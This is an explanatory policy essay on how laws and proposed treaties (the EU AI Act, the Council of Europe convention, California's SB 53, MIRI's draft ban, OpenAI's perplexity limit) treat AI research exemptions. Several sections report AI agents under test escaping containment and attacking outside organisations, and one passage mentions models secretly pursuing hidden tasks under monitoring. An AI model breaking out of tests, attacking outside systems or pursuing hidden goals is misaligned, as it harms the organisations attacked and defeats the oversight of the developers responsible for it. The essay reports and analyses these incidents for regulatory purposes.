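Governments that restricted AI research would almost certainly want to exempt safety research, which aims to make AI systems safer or better understood. But an unsafe model is often also a bad product. Customers want a model that follows instructions, admits when it does not know something and does not delete their files, so researchers who work on these problems make models more useful as well as safer.

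The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it largely to make AI follow human wishes. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The technique then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A treaty that had exempted safety research in 2020 would probably have exempted this work.

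OpenAI's response to its long-running model in July 2026 reduced a danger and also removed a reason not to use the model. The company learned from the model's failures how to make such a model behave better over long tasks.

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether more capable AI models also score higher on safety benchmarks. The researchers gave each of many models a single capability score, calculated from its results on ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. On many safety benchmarks, models with higher capability scores did better. A developer could therefore raise its safety score by building a stronger model and then present this as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

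The overlap depends partly on what a benchmark measures. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 60 per cent confidence every time and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated because their confidence matches their accuracy, so a pure calibration error is zero for both. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model scores better because it knows more. *Safetywashing* recommends measures of pure calibration error, which leave out general ability by design.

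The study's correlation across models does not prove that any particular safety method makes a model more capable, since developers of strong models may spend more on safety. The study dates from 2024 and left out several fields without established benchmarks, including transparency and the detection of hidden "trojan" behaviour. Some of the most separable safety work may be in those fields.

Defenders of an exemption can name several kinds of work that do little to make a model more capable. Security engineers protect weights from theft. Other specialists build sandboxes, test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or remove dangerous knowledge from it. Researchers also study how to catch a model that misbehaves. In one experiment, METR had one AI model review another's actions and flag when the other model was secretly pursuing a second task. The results depended on the relative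 strength of the two models. Monitoring has commercial value because a company that can catch mistakes will give its agents more freedom, but it does not make the agents more capable.

An exemption limited to such work would be reasonable. The researchers in METR's experiment needed to run capable models but not to train a more capable one, so a treaty could let safety researchers study existing models freely while restricting the training of stronger ones, whatever its stated purpose. Some researchers would reasonably object that they need the newest models to find the newest dangers. But an exemption that let anyone train a stronger model for the sake of safety would cover much of what the leading companies already say they are doing.

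Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much of their research goes to capabilities and how much to safety. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. An inspector enforcing an exemption for safety research would need both kinds of information from companies that regard the details of their training as secret.

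## Research exemptions in existing AI law

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024, and the treaty's research exemption does not seem to have delayed it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for about two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan, and Costa Rica and the Holy See, which had both taken part in the cloning talks.

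Parties to the treaty promise to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless someone tests a system in a way that could interfere with them. A company may therefore train a program to sort job applications without regard to the treaty, but a trial on real applicants could fall under it. This condition depends on what the test could do to other people, so officials can apply it without knowing what the researchers intended.

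The convention gives governments broader exemptions for their own research. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

The negotiators did much of the drafting in closed meetings, and their published drafts do not show which delegation proposed each clause. The EU had an obvious reason to want a research exemption, since it was writing similar ones into its own AI Act. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had instructions to keep the two texts compatible. Governments argued much harder about whether the treaty should cover companies. The United States wanted it to bind mainly public bodies, while the Commission wanted it to cover private developers too. Under the final treaty, each party may choose how to deal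 with companies, which probably matters more for frontier AI than the research clause does.

The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and six other European states signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, and it still didn't have them a year after the first signings.

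### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, carries large fines, so companies have more reason to argue about its limits. It has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for "scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

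The EU AI Act exempts research based on its purpose in Article 2(6) and its stage of development in Article 2(8). A university that trains a small model only to study how models learn to deceive can rely on Article 2(6) for as long as the model exists. A company testing a chatbot can rely on Article 2(8) only until it launches the chatbot.

EU legislators explained the exemption in Recital 25, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer). They wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. But they added that any other AI system used for research stays subject to the Act, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt just because chemists use it in a laboratory.

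The research exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the boundary between that and laboratory work is unclear. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a diagnostic system that collects live data in a hospital without showing doctors its results. Regulators might consider this real-world testing if the system is doing the job it was designed for, but purely technical checks might still count as development.

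The Act also does not define "scientific research". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which treats scientific research more leniently than product development. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product development can run at full factory scale. By analogy, building a small faulty model to study its faults would be scientific research, but work to make a company's models more capable would be product development.

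The analogy is sensible but not binding. The recitals to the EU's data protection regulation, by contrast, say that "scientific research" should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A company that trained a model only to automate its own AI research, and never sold it, could cite those recitals to claim the exemption in Article 2(6).

### When the duties on general-purpose models begin

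The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control. These duties apply to companies that place such models on the EU market, which the Act defines as first making a model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

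Other parts of the Act apply earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

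These provisions are consistent if the duties apply retroactively. Suppose a company tests a model in May, the model escapes in July and the company starts selling it in the EU in October. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, could then ask whether the company had properly assessed the risks in May. If the company scrapped the model in August instead, it could argue that it had never placed a general-purpose model on the market and so never owed those duties. That gives developers a good reason to scrap a dangerous model, but also protects a company that keeps one and uses it in secret.

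### Models used only by a developer's staff

It is disputed whether the Act covers such internal use, which can last a long time. OpenAI's staff, for instance, had access to GPT-4 for six months before its public release.

Pistillo argues that the Act applies to most internal use. "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU, so a developer that gives its Paris engineers an unreleased coding agent has arguably put that system into service. The rules on general-purpose AI concern models rather than systems, but Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. The Commission's guidelines also list use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

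The same recital has an exception for purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. A company might be able to claim this exception for an agent that sorts invoices, but could hardly do so for one that writes the software for its next commercial model.

Pistillo's reading is plausible, but it depends heavily on a recital, and EU judges do not let recitals override the articles of a law. It also depends on where people use the system. A developer could give an unreleased agent only to staff in California. Article 2(1)(c) might still apply if staff in Europe used the agent's output, but EU officials would struggle to find out that they had.

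### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at two companies broke into outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

OpenAI's breach came days before 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models and fine their developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the office's evaluation unit. Developers' duties had applied for a year by then, but a company could still contest a fine for something that happened before August.

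Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that the office had sent requests and "started enforcing these rules". Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that she did not name the companies. In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. It said officials had asked them about every case in which a model broke containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

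Lawyers doubted that the Commission had authority to investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

An unnamed Commission official replied, also to Euronews, that the office would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

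By December the Commission seemed to be considering a different argument. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales for a violation.

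### Which reading fits the text

Scannell has the stronger argument about escapes. The Act defines both placing on the market and putting into service as forms of supply, and a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Putting a system into service also means supplying it for its intended purpose, and hacking Hugging Face was surely not this agent's intended purpose. The European Commission's public guide, *Scope and objectives*, says that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release.

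The official's reading would be easy to defend under the Council of Europe convention, which makes the exemption for testing depend on possible effects. Article 2(8) has no such condition. Its closest equivalent is the exception for real-world testing, but an agent accidentally breaking into a live platform does not fit the Act's definition of such testing well, even though it is acting in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial to gather data and check that a system complies with the rules, which the developer is expected to plan.

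The comparison with a virus doesn't help the official much either, because governments impose containment rules on laboratories before anything escapes. An AI Office that could act only after an escape would be in a weaker position than the inspectors of an ordinary virus laboratory.

The argument reported in December is stronger because it relies on duties that the Act does contain. It works best if the company later sold the model in the EU. It would also work if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale, since Article 2(8) covers only testing before release. The case may therefore depend less on what the agents did than on which models they used and when those models went on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers should continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The code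 is voluntary, but a company that has signed it would find it awkward to argue that the risks of testing should not concern the AI Office.

The Commission's best chance of winning on the broader reading is to argue from the exemption's purpose. The Court of Justice of the EU, which would hear an appeal against a fine, often interprets laws in light of their aims. It might accept that an exemption intended to protect scientists was not meant to excuse harm to outsiders.

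Even if the Commission wins, its powers suit released products better than unreleased models. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but a company cannot recall a model it never sold. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using these powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

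Other laws may apply to an AI system's escape whether or not the AI Act does. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A hacking law doesn't exempt research, but its penalties come after the damage, and prosecutors usually have to show that a person meant to break in.

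### California's approach to internal use

California avoided part of this problem by naming internal use in its law. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from "internal use" of their frontier models (quoted in Pistillo). These developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

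| Situation | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in a closed environment | Exempt | Exempt, though risk duties may apply backwards after a sale | No general research exemption |
| Test that reaches outside systems | Covered if it could interfere with rights | Disputed | Developer must report it if it is serious enough |
| Staff use an unreleased model | Unclear whether this counts as "made available" | Disputed | Covered |
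| Public release | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The main benefit of covering internal use is that the state does not have to wait for a product. A company cannot avoid the law by keeping its best model for its own engineers, a loophole that is the biggest weakness of rules that apply only once a model reaches the market. Officials also receive information before an accident, which they can compare with the company's account afterwards. Because the engineers who test a model and those who work with it are all inside the company, regulators will less often have to tell them apart, though they may still have to sometimes because the law does not define "internal use".

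The law requires little of companies. Each company writes its own plan, and no official has to approve a model before staff use it. The state keeps the summaries confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from checking them. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Companies must report loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so they might not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size.

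Those low demands probably made it easier for California to cover internal use. If the EU copied California's clause and kept its own fines, the AI Office would no longer have to wait for a sale before acting. But companies would have far more reason to argue about which tests count as use.

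## Proposed limits on frontier AI and what each does with research

California regulates developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but lets them keep training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed proposal for an international ban, would outlaw training at a hundredth of that scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published it in November 2025. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at every kind of thinking, and MIRI expects it to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Under the proposal, the United States and China would join first and bring in other countries later, but MIRI admits that neither government is ready to sign.

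### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or computing operations. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show officials its code and data beforehand, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would each have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would not need permission. People could keep using existing models, but could not give them more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training.

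These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* puts the number of models above 10<sup>25</sup> at about 30 in 2025. The treaty would therefore forbid companies to repeat training runs they have already completed. The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap ships they already had.

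Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could break the ban only very slowly.

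Under the draft treaty, a developer that exceeded the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever it said it was doing. Inspectors would only have to count operations, not judge the developer's purpose, much as chemical weapons inspectors weigh a nerve agent.

Even the article on training restricts research. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques on a list kept by the treaty's technical agency. A scientist who invented a better way to train models could not try it at that scale until the agency added it to the list.

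### The research that Article VIII restricts

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of otherwise evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The first kind leads directly towards superintelligence. The drafters included the others largely to protect inspections. For example, more efficient chips let a data centre do the same work with less electricity, which makes it easier to hide.

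A division of the technical agency would class each piece of restricted research as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The draft treaty does not specify which of the four kinds of research would belong in which class, so a legislature would have to ratify the treaty before knowing which research it banned.

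Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay lawful as long as it did not advance general abilities. The agency could also exempt particular training runs, even very large ones, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medicine. Safety research would have no general exemption, and one would be hard to write because much of that work also makes models more useful.

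Officials would often find it hard to predict whether work on one application would advance general abilities. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in a paper about machine translation. A reasonable official could have classed that work as a specific application and allowed it. According to an estimate the drafters cite, the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2.

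After such a discovery, the agency's director could immediately change which research is restricted if waiting would endanger security. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning to add Novichoks to their list of controlled chemicals. But the director's change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so the country whose scientists had made the discovery could block the change and keep the research legal.

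### Why a limit on computing leads to a limit on research

The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it here because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>t</sup> FLOP after t years. The requirement would reach the permission threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP when 3<sup>t</sup> = 100, after ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

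| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 days |

In the fifth year, anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could train the model without permission and without declaring the chips. Governments could respond by cutting the thresholds to a third every year, which would lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and a fifth of one H100 after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so by then inspectors would have to monitor home computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would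 be wrong even if it were.

The best argument for restricting research is that it reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and so weakens a limit on computing over time. Anyone who wants a lasting limit without a research ban has to answer this argument. It is less certain how soon the problem would arise. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the computation needed halved every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Across that range, a hundredfold fall would take between just under three years and almost eight.

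Newer evidence suggests that a factor of three may be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after pretraining. The models' average error, called the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, so these figures cannot replace Ho's. But if algorithms now improve at twice the old pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's progress as a whole, the computation needed would fall ninefold a year, and the hundredfold fall would take only 2.1 years.

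Progress can also come in jumps. At a threefold improvement per year, another discovery as large as the transformer would use up nearly two of the 4.2 years at once, with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few chips, which would make the limits on chips matter little.

A research ban would slow this erosion but might not stop it, because people could keep running existing models. The drafters judged in August 2025 that no model seemed capable enough to advance AI research substantially by itself, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgement is much less convincing now that AI is speeding up research at leading companies. If a treaty left today's models in use, inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on, which the drafters concede would be more invasive.

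### Checks on researchers

Under Article IX, each government would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers near the boundary, punished violations and took reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The drafters think this is feasible because few people are critical to building frontier models. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could probably keep track of a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI. The drafters accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a new kind of AI.

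A less intrusive check would be to inspect the code for training runs that need permission. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique there, they would know that somebody had done restricted research, without having to work out what the researchers had intended. But this would catch only developers who submit their code.

The draft provides for surprise inspections of secret sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agreed by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would receive asylum. This leaves the treaty's checks weakest in the two countries where most frontier research takes place, though it may be realistic, since neither country would accept inspections it could not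 refuse.

Paying for researchers to do other work might help more than interviews. The treaty would put many of them out of work, and its drafters cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills.

### The superintelligence statement and the red lines call

Other proposals are much shorter and leave the research question open. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

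The ban in the statement starts at "development", a word that caused disputes under both the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. On a narrow reading, only a company building a superintelligent model would break the ban, and research on algorithms would stay lawful. On a broad reading, OpenAI and its competitors are already developing superintelligence, since several of them say it is their goal. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures, because people who wanted to stop only the last step could sign alongside people who wanted to stop frontier training now. Negotiators drafting a treaty would have to choose between these two positions.

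The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The organisers' examples include control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement.

Red lines of this kind prohibit a use or a behaviour, so almost all research would stay lawful. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, does not affect work on algorithms. Bans on behaviour are harder to apply, because developers test whether a model can copy itself by letting it try. Negotiators would need to exempt such tests, or the safest course for developers would be not to run them. The exemption would need rules on containment, since models under test escaped at two companies in 2026.

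### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that AI companies could adopt without waiting for a treaty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Lower perplexity means a better model. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

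He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about two). At the pace that Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, a developer would pass through that range in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier pace. Companies that wanted to agree on a series of limits would have to negotiate quickly.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, put the idea in more general terms. The company's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Developers could pass each limit once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify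 where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A perplexity limit would prohibit developers from pretraining a model to a perplexity below an agreed figure. Research on algorithms would stay lawful, as would reinforcement learning on existing models and use by the company's own staff. The limit would not erode as a computing threshold does, because it applies to the trained model's performance rather than the computation used to train it. If algorithms became three times as efficient, a developer would reach the same limit with a third of the computation.

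Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better methods without using them. Thieves could steal these methods, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. The three forecasters would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms, which brings them close to MIRI's Article VIII. They support the perplexity limit even without this addition, because a delay is useful in itself and companies could improve the rules over time.

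Comparing companies would take some care because Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its perplexity per token look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their losses per token would be 0.70 and 0.56, so the second company would seem to have crossed a limit that the first had only just reached. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would largely solve this.

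Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious problems in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published the company's own loss figures, but argued that measuring loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. His examples appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

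Jared Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has some evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

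Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last matters most for a research exemption, because a limit on acceleration would restrict research inside a company even if nobody trained a larger model or released one. Under Pachocki's proposal, an existing model could do as much of a company's research as the company liked.

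Such a limit would need evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk staff have. These evaluators would do a similar job to MIRI's embedded auditors, but Anthropic would invite them, whereas MIRI's auditors would come from the American and Chinese governments.

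| Proposal | Where the ban starts | Research that stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and research that officials class as banned | Work on specific applications, monitored "controlled" research, most study of existing models |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "Development" of superintelligence | Unclear |
| AI red lines call | Particular uses and behaviours | Nearly all, though tests for a forbidden behaviour need an exemption |
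| OpenAI's perplexity limit | Pretraining a model past an agreed figure | Algorithm research, reinforcement learning, research by existing models |
| Kaplan's reply | No fixed point; several measures together | Depends on the limits; AI-led research could fall under them |

### Objections to banning AI research

Critics of a ban on superintelligence itself say that it would come too late. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might learn that it had broken the ban only after the model existed. MIRI's drafters agree, so they restrict earlier steps, but this also bans a great many harmless models. Pachocki's measure partly addresses the problem, since a developer can follow the loss during training and stop a run before it reaches the limit. But nobody can tell from the loss alone which abilities the model has gained.

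The objection from scientific freedom is harder to answer because a ban on teaching and publishing would restrict speech as well as experiments. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so American judges could strike down part of Article VIII even after the Senate had approved the treaty.

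Researchers would also live under surveillance by two governments, one of them foreign. The drafters reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because an obedient superintelligence might give whoever controlled it, which they think might be between one and ten people, more power than any government has had. They also suggest safeguards, such as letting a home government supervise interviews. Anyone who shares their forecast will find this convincing, but others would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative tyranny. An American company would have particular reason to object to Chinese officials questioning its engineers, since the technical agency would have to pass everything it learned to both governments.

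People would also lose some of AI's benefits. OpenAI says that AI already speeds up scientific discovery and helps to find treatments for diseases. MIRI's drafters accept that their treaty would give up some benefits, but they would let people keep using existing models and building specialised ones. This reply has become stronger since 2025 because existing models can now do much more. But much of the best scientific work now comes from general-purpose models, which weakens the reply because the exemption for specific applications would not allow anyone to train a better general-purpose model.

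Keeping existing models in use would also undermine the treaty, since the same model that helps a chemist can help someone improve training algorithms. The longer governments take to agree on a ban, the more useful the existing models will be, and the harder it will be to restrict research without restricting the use of those models.

The most damaging objection to MIRI's draft as a legal text is that the boundary is undefined. Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly", "dramatically" and "materially", without giving figures. MIRI calls its definition of AI "possibly too broad" and leaves several other details to unwritten annexes. It could cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also left the details of inspection to later agreements. But those agreements dealt with how to check a ban on nuclear weapons, whereas officials here would also decide what was banned.

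A numerical limit could narrow the gap. For example, a treaty might restrict any training method that cut the computation needed for a standard set of tasks by more than a fifth. Scientists would understand such a rule, and inspectors could test a method against it. But someone has to do the research to find out whether a method exceeds the limit, and the gain might appear only in large models, where the treaty would forbid the test. Officials would have to decide many cases from a written proposal, as reviewers of dangerous virus experiments do. They would sometimes approve a method as important as the transformer, which was first presented as an improvement in machine translation, because they didn't foresee its wider uses.

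## How talks on an AI research exemption would probably go

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that train frontier models. Their presidents discussed AI at three summits in 2026, but the two countries have not opened negotiations on any of the proposed limits. Neither they nor other governments have published a position on a research exemption, so what follows about what they want for research is inferred from what they have said and done about AI in general.

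### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American government relies mainly on voluntary promises. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to let officials see their most capable models up to 30 days before release, but expressly does not require a license. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump had put off signing a draft with a 90-day period after industry objected. He signed the 30-day version less than two weeks later, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Both versions time the review by a model's release, so a model used only by a company's own staff would never trigger it.

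In September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions possible future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

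Trump opposes international rules on AI, though reports differ on how far his objection goes. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation. If Anadolu's wording is accurate, he may have been rejecting only rules made by international bodies, which would leave room for a deal with China alone. His officials also disagree with one another. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) describes a task force that has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

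China sounds more willing. President Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries should keep "the development of AI" under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But China's official account of those talks, summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, promised joint work against the "misuse and abuse" of AI. People misuse models that already exist, so a negotiating mandate with that wording would exclude research before drafting began, much as the word "reproductive" would have done in the cloning talks.

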